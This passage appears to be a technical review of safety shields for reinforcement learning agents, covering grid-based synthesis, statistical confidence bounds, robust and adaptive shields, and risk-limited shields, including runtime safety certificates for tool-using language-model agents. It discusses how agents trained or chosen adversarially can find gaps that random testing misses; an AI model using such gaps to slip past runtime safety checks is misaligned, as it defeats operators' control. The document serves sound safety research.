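| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 min | Start judged unsafe |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 9, 18 min | Shield |
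| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2, 3, 4 | 16, 38, 79 min | Shield |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min | Start judged unsafe |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2, 3, 4 | 32 min, 1 h 37 min, 5 h 23 min | Shield |

None of the shields in the table allowed a violation in the test runs. The oil pump took longest because it has the most variables, and a system with $k$ variables needs $n^k$ simulations per cell. Doubling $n$ quadruples the simulations for a system with two variables and multiplies them by eight for a system with three. The number of cells also grows with the number of variables, so the method is practical only for systems with few of them. In later work, the Aalborg group mostly tries to get around that limit.

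### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

When the grid rules out safe states, it is often because the edges of its cells cut across the system's natural paths. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* therefore changes the coordinates before laying the grid. For the point that circles the origin, the better coordinates are its angle and its distance from the origin. The distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to a cell that touches it, and the computation removes no more cells after the first marking.

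For the ball, the useful quantity is the mechanical energy, which for a mass of 1 kilogram is

$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

With energy and velocity as coordinates, a ball in free flight stays at the same energy level, and the imaginary loss of energy mostly disappears. The grid shrank from 520,000 cells to 650, and the shield took 1.3 seconds to compute. The paper compares this with 19 minutes, but that figure is for a grid of 3.6 million cells in the 2023 experiment. A grid of 900,000 cells in that experiment took a little over 2 minutes with $n = 4$, so the speedup on comparable grids is probably closer to a hundredfold than to the thousandfold that the paper claims.

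The simulations still run in the original coordinates. The algorithm picks a point in the new grid, converts it to height and velocity, simulates one period, and converts the result back to the new coordinates. This works best when each point in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one original state. Energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and with those coordinates the algorithm marked every cell unsafe.

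The other two examples gave smaller gains. For a satellite that must avoid obstacles while circling a centre, using angle and distance as coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the researchers knew of no helpful conserved quantity, so they ran the backward computation for only three steps on a coarse grid to find roughly where the boundaries between permitted and forbidden actions lie. They then fitted a curve to these boundaries and used the distance from the curve as a new coordinate. This cut the grid from 900 cells to 400 and suggests a way to find good coordinates without physical insight.

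### Separate shields for several agents

Each agent added to a shared environment increases the number of variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* computes a separate small shield for each agent. Its main example is a line of cars in which every car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it.

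No shield can keep a car in the middle of the line safe on its own, because the car behind might run into it, and in this model a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. The shield for every car except the last is therefore built on the assumption that the car behind will not cause a crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. The argument is not circular because the assumptions follow an order, ending with the last car, which needs none.

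Separate shields take far less time to compute than a joint shield. For three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

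Separate shields allow the agents less freedom than a joint shield, which can permit combinations of actions that are safe only because the agents coordinate. Engineers also have to find the individual safety rules by hand and put the agents in a suitable order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an order by checking all the agents' promises together in one fixed-point computation. In the paper's simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. Without promises, each shield has to forbid 1, but if one agent promises always to choose 0, the other may safely choose 1. The method searches a finite collection of such promises for a combination that is safe and earns a high reward. Because it assumes an exact finite model of the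 environment, it does not close the gap that sampling leaves in a hybrid system.

### Automating the method

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers wrote the sampling code for each system by hand. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates this step inside Uppaal, a modelling and verification tool from Aalborg University. The user specifies the safety rule, the range of each relevant variable and the number of cells, and Uppaal Coshy builds the shield. It also handles controllers that act at irregular intervals.

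The user still makes choices that affect safety. The user chooses which variables to leave out of the grid, and the tool sets these to their initial values in every simulation. This is harmless for a counter of past hits, but it can produce an unsound shield if the variable influences the motion. The user also chooses how to treat simulations that leave the grid, as when the ball falls faster than the highest speed in the range. By default the tool reports an error, but the user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe, much like the "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues, or declare it unsafe. If the outside is declared unsafe, the shield for the ball also forbids hits that would make the ball too fast.

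Coshy also reduces the storage a shield needs, which matters for controllers with little memory. A shield usually permits the same actions across large blocks of neighbouring cells, so Coshy merges these cells into bigger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Compression doesn't change which actions the shield permits. It reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions for the ball, and 136,800 cells to 571 regions for the voltage converter.

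The automated version is weaker than the handmade one in one respect, because it does not sample random quantities evenly. The tool could not reliably detect where a model uses randomness, so it draws random values and repeats each simulation $m$ times. This allows any probability distribution, including those without an upper limit, but it can easily miss rare outcomes. For example, a system with two variables, $n = 3$ and $m = 20$ gets 180 simulations for each cell and action. If each simulation has a one in a thousand chance of a dangerous outcome, there is about an 84% chance that none of the 180 shows it. Even sampling would be more likely to catch such an outcome if it lies at the extreme end of a random quantity's range, as the ball's weakest bounce does. The developers expect that the tool could sample many sources of randomness evenly in future. For now they recommend checking the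 finished shield with Uppaal's statistical tests, in which none of their four example shields allowed a violation in 10,000 runs.

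## What a statistical guarantee says

A shield built from simulations has no safety proof, so Brorholt and colleagues tested each of theirs on a million simulated runs with an agent that picks its actions at random. If no run broke the safety rule, they gave a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe. The interval was [99.9995%, 100%] for every shield they tested on the cruise control, the voltage converter and the oil pump. How reassuring this is depends on how long a run lasts and how hard a random agent tests the shield.

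### From a million clean runs to a bound

Let $p$ be the probability that a run breaks the rule. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^N$. The 99% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to $\alpha = 0.01$:

$$(1-p)^N = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so a million runs without a violation give an upper bound of 4.6 violations per million runs. The probability of a safe run is then at least 99.99954%, which rounds to the printed 99.9995%. Replacing $\alpha$ by $\alpha/2$, as is common for two-sided intervals, raises the bound to 5.3 per million, but the rounded figure stays the same.

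The 99% describes the test, not the probability that the shield is safe. If the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than one in a hundred such tests would run without a violation.

The results for the bouncing ball don't fit this calculation. Their interval starts at 99.9999%, or one violation per million runs, which would require about 4.6 million runs without a violation (about 3 million if the printed figure is rounded up). A million such runs support that bound with only 63% confidence. The paper mentions only the million runs and does not explain the difference, so it seems safer to use 99.9995% for the ball as well.

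Twenty shields passed the test across the four systems, and each interval has a 1% chance of error. Having 99% confidence in all twenty at once requires dividing $\alpha$ by 20, which raises the bound to 7.6 per million. The correction is small here, but it matters more if engineers keep adjusting a shield until one version passes, because each attempt is another opportunity for a faulty shield to pass by chance.

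### How much operation the test covers

The bound applies per run, so what it means in practice depends on how long a run lasts. A run of the ball ends after 120 seconds. For the converter, Brorholt and colleagues report costs per 120 microseconds. They do not state how long the runs in the safety tests were, so the table assumes these lengths.

| | Bouncing ball | Voltage converter |
|---|---|---|
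| Assumed length of a run | 120 seconds | 120 microseconds |
| Operation covered by a million runs | 3.8 years | 2 minutes |
| Runs in a year of operation | 263,000 | 263 billion |
| Violations per year that the bound does not exclude | 1.2 | 1.2 million |

The test results are consistent with violation rates as high as about one a year for the ball and one every 26 seconds for the converter. The true rates could be much lower, since the tests found no violations, but the same interval is far weaker evidence of safety for the converter than for the ball.

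The total test time needed does not depend on the length of each run. To rule out an average of one violation a year with 99% confidence, the runs must add up to 4.6 years without a violation. That takes 1.2 million runs of the ball but 1.2 trillion runs of the converter, because its runs are much shorter.

This arithmetic treats a year as a series of independent restarts. In each test run, the ball starts at rest from a height between 7 and 10 metres, whereas in continuous operation each two-minute stretch begins where the last one ended. The test therefore misses any dangerous states that take longer than two minutes to reach. But if most violations follow from an unlucky start, continuous operation is safer than the table suggests.

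The test also can't reveal errors in the simulator, because the shield and the test runs are based on the same model of the ball. If a real ball lost more speed in a bounce than the model allows, a billion more simulated runs would not show it.

### Does a random agent test the shield hard enough?

The million-run bound applies only to the shield combined with a random agent. Brorholt and colleagues chose this agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely most of the time and so rarely challenge the shield. This is a reasonable concern, and the random agent did find an unsafe run under the ball shield with the fewest samples.

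However, the states where a sampled shield may fail lie along the edge of the safe set, and an agent may earn more reward by going there. In the cruise control, the reward favours following the other car as closely as possible, and in the ball game it favours hitting the ball as rarely as possible.

A random agent attempts a hit in about half of the 1,200 control periods, or about 600 times per run, while the unshielded learned strategy needs about 48 hits. Many of these attempts have no effect because the ball is too low. But whenever the ball rises above 4 metres, the random agent will probably hit it within a few tenths of a second. It therefore probably keeps the ball moving faster than a player that hits sparingly would, and spends less time in the low-energy states where the shield has to force a hit.

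Random agents are also unlikely to find long sequences. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step, and a gap opens only after 40 specific choices in a row. The probability that a random agent starts this sequence at a given step is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. Even in a million runs with 1,200 possible starting steps each, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the gap. A trained agent could follow the same sequence in every run if doing so earned a reward.

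*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the choice of agent matters. It tested three controllers under the same shield for 40,000 episodes each. The worst policy that the shield permits reached an unsafe state in 1% of episodes, while the rates for a random controller and a competent one rounded to 0.000. Even if the random controller had no failures at all, the zero-failure formula would give it a 99% bound of 0.012%, and the worst policy's rate was almost ninety times higher than that.

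This shows that a bound from a random agent can be badly wrong for another agent, but not that ordinary training produces such an agent. The worst policy was designed to cause harm, and the competent controller, which pursued a task, did no worse than the random one. (The competent controller also had an easier test, because its episode ended as soon as it proposed a forbidden action.)

Ordinary training did find the weak spot in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of accidents, then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the trained agent took the risky road, and about 40% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, none were. The gap came from the short lookahead, not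 from missing samples. Testing with an agent that chose at random would have underestimated the trained agent's risk by about half, because the random agent would have taken the risky road only about half the time. It would still have found the problem within a few runs, because the gap was only one choice away from the start. Random agents are least reliable for gaps that take many steps to reach.

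*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) avoids the choice of a test agent by calling a shield safe only if it makes every policy safe. For a finite model with known probabilities, the paper checks this by computing the risk of the worst policy that the shield allows. Nobody can compute this risk exactly for most hybrid systems. An engineer could still approximate it by training an agent that is rewarded for breaking the rule, and running it under the shield alongside the random one. Any violation would expose a gap in the shield, but a run without violations would still prove little, since the training might have failed to find a gap.

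### Bounds that hold for every agent

A bound computed from data can hold for every agent if the statistics describe the environment. The method estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state, puts a confidence interval around each estimate, and computes the shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, no agent that obeys the shield can exceed the computed risk.

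Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for finite models. They draw $N$ samples for every pair of state and action, and use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard exact interval for a proportion. If a next state never appears in the $N$ samples, the upper end of its interval is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted error for that one interval. This is the zero-failure formula again, applied to a single transition instead of a whole run. The result gets smaller with more samples but never reaches zero, so samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible.

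A sampled shield skips this step and treats every unseen transition as impossible. In one of the Uppaal Coshy examples, a random walk against the clock, Brorholt and colleagues ran 320 simulations for each cell and action. An outcome that never occurred in them could still have a probability of up to 1.4%, averaged over the starting points, at 99% confidence.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need an extra assumption to close this gap. The engineer must know either which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ that every possible transition has. In the second case, the method adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states it has seen. Once the sum exceeds $1 - p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so no other transition is possible.

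Under these assumptions, they prove that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk of a violation below the chosen limit during and after training. This guarantee holds with the same confidence level as the intervals. They also prove that, under further conditions, the shield reduces reward only slightly once the intervals are narrow.

In experiments on three environments, each in two variants, these shields met the required safety level. Shields computed from plain estimates, without intervals, tended to earn good rewards but often missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that the method could not build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above 26% at 99% confidence. The case for the robust shield therefore rests mainly on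 the proof. The failures of the plain estimates are more informative than the robust shield's successes, because a few violations can show that a shield is unsafe.

The method can't be applied directly to the ball. It requires a finite model in which each state and action together determine fixed probabilities for the next state. A grid cell and an action don't determine such probabilities, because the next cell also depends on where the ball is within the current cell.

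### Using data that nobody planned

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can sample any state as often as they like. Baheri and Wei instead work with logs of software agents built on language models, which act by calling tools and may do something irreversible, such as deleting a database. How often an action appears in these logs may depend on its earlier outcomes. If an agent stops using a tool after the tool first fails, the record of that tool always ends with a failure. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a fixed sample size, so they can be wrong for such data.

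The solution is to fix a number $n_0$ for every pair of state and action before looking at the logs, and then to use exactly the first $n_0$ outcomes. If the logs contain fewer, the method assumes nothing about that pair except which outcomes are possible. For $k$ possible outcomes and $R$ pairs, the estimated probabilities then differ from the true ones by a total of at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}$$

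for all pairs at once, with confidence $1-\delta$. With two outcomes, 100 pairs, 1,000 visits to each and 99% confidence, $\beta$ is about 0.14. The worst-case calculation can then shift 7 percentage points of probability to the more dangerous outcome. If that outcome never occurred, a Clopper–Pearson interval with the same overall confidence would allow only about 1.1 points. A useful bound on rare accidents can therefore take a lot of data.

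The resulting bound holds for every controller that obeys the shield, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the analysis. An engineer chooses a list of yes-or-no facts to describe the state, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The bound is valid only if the rest of the agent's history doesn't affect what happens next once these facts and the action are known. The engineer must also list every possible outcome of every action, because the guarantee no longer holds if one is missing.

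In one experiment, the logs of a file system contained no example of a particular hazard. A method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified the system as safe, and then failed. The shield of Baheri and Wei remained safe because it still allowed for the hazard. They also ran seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, for 1,050 episodes in total, with no unsafe outcome. Applying the zero-failure formula to that record alone would give a bound of 0.44% on the rate of unsafe episodes for this mix of controllers.

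### Separating the data for building from the data for certifying

A shield can look safe on the data used to build it because it has fit chance patterns in that data. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore collect two independent datasets, one to find a candidate safe set and the other only to check it.

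Their safe set is a probabilistic version of the one in the safety game. From every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the system stays inside forever. With $N = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, for example, the system could have a 63% chance of leaving the set within 100 steps.

To handle continuous states, the method assumes a linear MDP. This means that the probability of moving from state $s$ under action $a$ into any region $B$ is a weighted sum of $d$ terms,

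$$w_1(B)\,g_1(s,a) + w_2(B)\,g_2(s,a) + \dots + w_d(B)\,g_d(s,a),$$

where the features $g_i$ are known functions and the weights $w_i$ are unknown. The method can then estimate the chance of staying safe by linear regression, and subtract a margin for statistical error. Repeating this backwards from the last step gives a cautious estimate for every state.

To check the candidate set, the method keeps it fixed and runs the backward calculation once on the second set of data. If every state in the candidate still passes, the method accepts the set. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence, a set that passes has the required property. The second set of data has to come from fresh restarts under a fixed policy that does not depend on what the agent has learned, so splitting the agent's own records in two afterwards is not enough. Each new version of the shield also needs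 new test data. When $N$ is greater than 1, each permitted action is safe only if a suitable action follows it, so the guarantee does not hold if the agent combines permitted actions freely.

The experiment used a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The researchers trained two kinds of learning agent, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. Without the shield, 9 of each agent's 30 training runs were free of violations. With the shield, all 30 were. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for DQN and fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA.

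These are good results, but the theorem does not fully cover them. The car's next position and velocity follow exactly from its current ones and the action, and no finite set of features can exactly represent infinitely many different deterministic outcomes. Hashimoto and colleagues present the linear model as a practical compromise, not a literal description of a real system. In the experiment, they also set the margin for error with a tuning parameter separate from the theorem's confidence level. The 30 clean runs are therefore better read as a test result. By themselves, they give 99% confidence that the chance of a violation is at most 14% per training run.

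### Shields that change while the agent learns

Collecting data before a shield exists may cause accidents. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues address this by estimating an interval for each transition probability while the agent trains and recomputing the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assume a finite model in which the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The shield normally permits an action if, under the worst probabilities in these intervals, the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose estimated probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

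This method guarantees less than the previous ones. The researchers compare several ways to estimate the probabilities, and only one gives intervals with a proven confidence for a finite amount of data. It needs so much data that its shield sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful. The default estimation method narrows its intervals faster but has no such proof. Even the proven intervals are calculated from however many visits the agent happens to have made, so Baheri and Wei's warning about logs seems to apply to them too.

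Training is not fully shielded either. In 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids. This is deliberate, because a cautious shield can't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions that haven't been tried enough. With exploration limited to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

The risk of each final policy was computed exactly from the true model, not estimated from test runs. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield and 3.9% with the default adaptive shield, but the average reward fell from about 30 to 8. In a task about avoiding collisions between aircraft, the adaptive shield left a risk of 8.3%, above the 5% that it normally allows, and mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions. Caution could also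 backfire by keeping the agent on a familiar but imperfect route, because frequently visited states had narrower intervals and so looked safer, relative to other states, than they were.

More frequent updates did not reliably reduce risk. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the risk from 8.2% to zero in the gravity task, but raised it from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task. In all these experiments the shield changed only between episodes. This is a sensible precaution, because *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves for its own type of shield that updating after every step can allow an unsafe policy, even when each version of the shield is safe.

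Better estimates would not have removed all of the risk. In the gravity task, a shield computed from the true probabilities left 4.5% of episodes unsafe, because the shield allows a limited risk by design.

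## Shields that allow a limited risk

A shield's safety guarantee can be probabilistic for two reasons. If an engineer estimates the shield's model from data, they may be, for example, 99% confident that the shield is right, and more data can raise that confidence. Even when the engineer knows exactly how likely each outcome is, they may decide to accept some risk, which more data doesn't reduce.

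Sometimes a useful shield is possible only if the engineer accepts some risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. In a safety game, the adversary can make them fail at every step, which may leave the controller without a safe action. A model in which they never fail would leave out a real danger. The review recommends modeling failures with some probability and keeping the overall risk low.

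### Limiting the risk of each action

A common design is the threshold shield. It judges an action by its lowest achievable risk, which is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. Write $m(s,a)$ for this risk and $m(s)$ for the lowest risk achievable from state $s$. Then $m(s)=1$ in every bad state, and elsewhere

$$m(s)=\min_a m(s,a), \qquad m(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,m(s').$$

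This resembles the backward computation for the safety game, but with an average over the outcomes instead of the worst one.

The simplest rule permits an action if $m(s,a)$ is at most some limit $\varepsilon$. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative limit instead. Their shield permits an action if

$$\delta \cdot m(s,a) \le \min_{a'} m(s,a').$$

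With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$, the shield blocks nothing. A relative limit always leaves the agent at least one action, even when every action is dangerous, whereas an absolute limit needs a fallback in that case. But if the safest action has no risk, twice its risk is still zero, so the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small. An additive version, which permits actions up to a fixed amount above the lowest risk, avoids this problem.

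Jansen and colleagues estimated their probabilities by counting the moves that other agents, such as the ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man, made in small training arenas. The shield treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so its risk figures are only as accurate as those estimates.

Threshold shields often look only a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. Suppose every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1%. The lowest achievable risk is then about 9.5% over 100 steps and more than 99.99% over 10,000 steps. With no time limit, it is 100% for every action, so the shield could no longer separate good actions from bad ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the mission length or the expected battery life as the horizon.

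### Acceptable risks that add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, because $m(s,a)$ assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, and nothing forces it to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two actions, A and B, and a rule that the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%. Any policy that takes B at most once satisfies the rule.

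Suppose that A is harmless and that B leads to a bad state with probability 8%. An agent that takes B now and A from then on has a total risk of 8%, so the shield permits B. At the next step, the shield makes the same calculation and permits B again. An agent that takes B four times has a total risk of $1-0.92^4$, or about 28%, although the shield approved every step. Taking B 50 times under the same limit would raise the risk to over 98%.

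The review describes three ways to design the shield for an agent that has to choose its second action:

| Option | When the shield permits B | Highest risk over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 28% |
| 2 | Only if the agent has not taken B before | 8% |
| 3 | Never | 0% |

The review chooses the first option. It argues that the second is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of past risks that did no harm, and that the third can end up blocking every action even when safe policies exist. The choice is reasonable in part. An agent that has survived a risk of B is in no more danger than before, so if B was acceptable then, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable now. But the first option does not meet the needs of an operator who wants at most one mission in ten to fail, because it limits the future risk at each step rather than the risk of the whole mission as seen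 from the start.

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues also leaves out past risk to keep the computation tractable. An agent can therefore take one permitted risk after another until it reaches a state where no action meets the limit and only the fallback is left.

An engineer could instead divide the total risk evenly over the steps. If each step can add at most 2.5 percentage points of risk, four steps can add at most 10. But this shield would never permit B, even though taking it once is acceptable.

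### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

For worst-case rules, the most permissive strategy is safe and restricts the agent as little as any safe shield can. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that when the rule allows a limited risk, no shield can in general both keep every agent within the limit and leave unchanged every policy that would have stayed within it anyway.

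The proof uses a small example. A run starts with a random step that leads to the left or the right branch with probability 50% each. In either branch, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that certainly leads to a bad state. The limit on the total risk is 50%. There are four deterministic policies:

| Choice in the left branch | Choice in the right branch | Total risk | Within the limit? |
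|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0% | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless | Fatal | 50% | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 100% | No |

Suppose the run goes left and the agent proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the second policy, which is within the limit. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right branch to stop the fourth policy, and it then interferes with the third policy.

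Recording the whole run doesn't help, because the shield's decision has to depend on what the agent would have done in the branch not taken. An engineer could find this out by analysing the complete policy, but shields are attractive largely because they make that analysis unnecessary. The paper extends the result to every limit strictly between 0 and 100% by adding another random step before the example. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, because a fatal action in one branch is then unacceptable whatever the agent does in the other.

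### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield sees only one branch, it needs some assumption about the others. The paper's optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far,

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big[m(s_k,a_k)-m(s_k)\big],$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that a run follows the observed path up to step $k$. The shield permits the agent's choice as long as this sum is at most the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.08. A second B in a row would add $0.92 \times 0.08$, for a total of about 0.154, so the shield blocks it. Here the optimistic shield has the same effect as the second option in the review.

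The optimistic shield fails when there are two branches. The fatal actions on the left and right each add $0.5 \times 1$ to the risk, which is exactly the limit, so the shield permits both and the total risk is 100%. The paper proves that the shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. However, it guarantees only that, at every point in a run, some safe policy would have made the same choices so far, so the agent's actual policy may still be unsafe.

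The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would act as dangerously as possible wherever the shield has not seen it act. It keeps every agent within the risk limit, but it can block many harmless policies. In the four-step example, it permits B only in the last step, after three A's. Before then, the agent could still take B at least twice, which would bring the total risk above 10%. With two branches, it blocks the fatal action in both, so the agent uses none of the 50% risk that the rule allows.

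A saturated shield lies between these two. It guarantees the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. One saturated shield for the two branches permits the fatal action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others split the risk, for instance by permitting policies that take the fatal action with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. All of them are safe and none is more permissive than the others, so someone has to decide where the agent may take its risks.

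The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists but has no general algorithm for computing one. Its construction approaches such a shield step by step, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of choices that an agent proposed. For each choice, it computes the highest risk of any policy that the shield would permit with that choice added, and adds the choice if this risk is within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because adding a risky but useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later. An online version starts without a log and adds choices between episodes.

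### How these shields performed

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, with three agents in each: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one. These are the results for the greedy agent in the larger drone task, with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Does it guarantee the limit? | Risk | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
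| None | No | 91.2% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | Yes | 0% | 16.0% |
| Threshold, additive | No | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | No | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | Yes | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built online | Yes | 19.7% | 73.3% |

In this task and the others, the pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as permitting only the safest actions. The optimistic shield blocked very little. With the risk limit set to 5%, the random agent in the corridor still had a 73% risk under the optimistic shield, practically the same as with no shield.

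The table shows one of a few cases in which the threshold shield kept the agent under the limit and permitted more than the constructed shields did. In the power-management problem, a threshold shield blocked nothing the greedy agent did and left a risk of 47.9%, even at a limit of 1%. In many of the tests, this type of shield either had no effect or permitted only the safest actions. The relative version permitted no risk in any of the tasks, because each task has a policy with zero risk.

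The constructed shields were usually the most permissive of those that met the limit, but how much they permit depends heavily on the agent. The researchers built each log-based shield from a million steps of the agent they then tested it on, so it would probably block more of a different agent's choices. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the log-based shield permitted no more than the safest-actions shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long sequence of choices. A version that ignored the history permitted 81% of choices there instead of 72%, but in other tasks ignoring the history made the shield much more restrictive.

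The risk figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later accidents. For the shields that guarantee a risk limit, the limit is proven to hold for every agent as long as the model is correct.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

A saturated shield has to fix in advance which branch gets how much risk, without knowing where a risk would earn the most reward. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave this decision to the agent. They add a number $q$ to every state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a future violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also a new level $q'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

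- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level $q$.
- No new level is below the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the agent always has a way to continue within its level.

In the two-branch example, the agent starts with $q = 0.5$. It can assign a level of 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to both. All three policies that respect the limit are available, and the fourth is excluded because it would need a level of 1 in both branches, for an average above 0.5. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that use only the agent's choices along the current path. Here the agent must divide the risk between the branches before it enters either one.

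The level never rises on average, and a bad state always has level 1, so the probability of ending in a bad state can't exceed the starting level. This keeps the total risk within the limit. In the four-step example, an agent with $q = 0.1$ that takes B has to assign level 1 to the bad outcome, which has an 8% chance. If it survives, its new level $q'$ satisfies $0.08 + 0.92\,q' \le 0.1$, so $q'$ is at most about 0.022, too low to take B again. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions, so it also covers an agent that is still learning.

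Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the enlarged system gets as much reward as the best policy that meets the risk limit in the original one, provided the lowest achievable risks are exact. In practice a computer approximates these risks, and its estimates must not be too low. The usual algorithm starts at zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would make some states look safer than they are. The researchers therefore used a variant that also computes an upper bound.

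The experiments combined the method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in six environments with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in the safety model. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing, and in the four grid worlds it came close to the highest possible reward. Two established methods that don't use a shield, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also seemed to learn to respect the limit, but neither found a good policy in every environment.

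The experiments alone can't confirm the strictest limit, 0.1%. Training in the environment with that limit lasted 25,000 steps, or about 625 episodes of the maximum 40 steps. Even if no accidents occurred in 625 episodes, that would rule out only accident rates above 0.7% with 99% confidence. The strict guarantee comes from the theorem, which requires the safety-relevant probabilities to be known. The later shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues for estimated probabilities relaxes this requirement. Accidents can still happen during training under a strict limit. At a limit of 5%, for example, a training run of 250 episodes may have a dozen accidents on average and still satisfy the limit.

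Unlike with an ordinary shield, the agent also has to observe its safety level and choose the next ones, which makes the learning problem larger and may slow learning. A controller trained without safety levels cannot choose them. To add this shield after training, an engineer would have to supply a rule for dividing the risk, and would face the same decision between branches as the designer of a saturated shield.

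## What happens when the shield is active during learning

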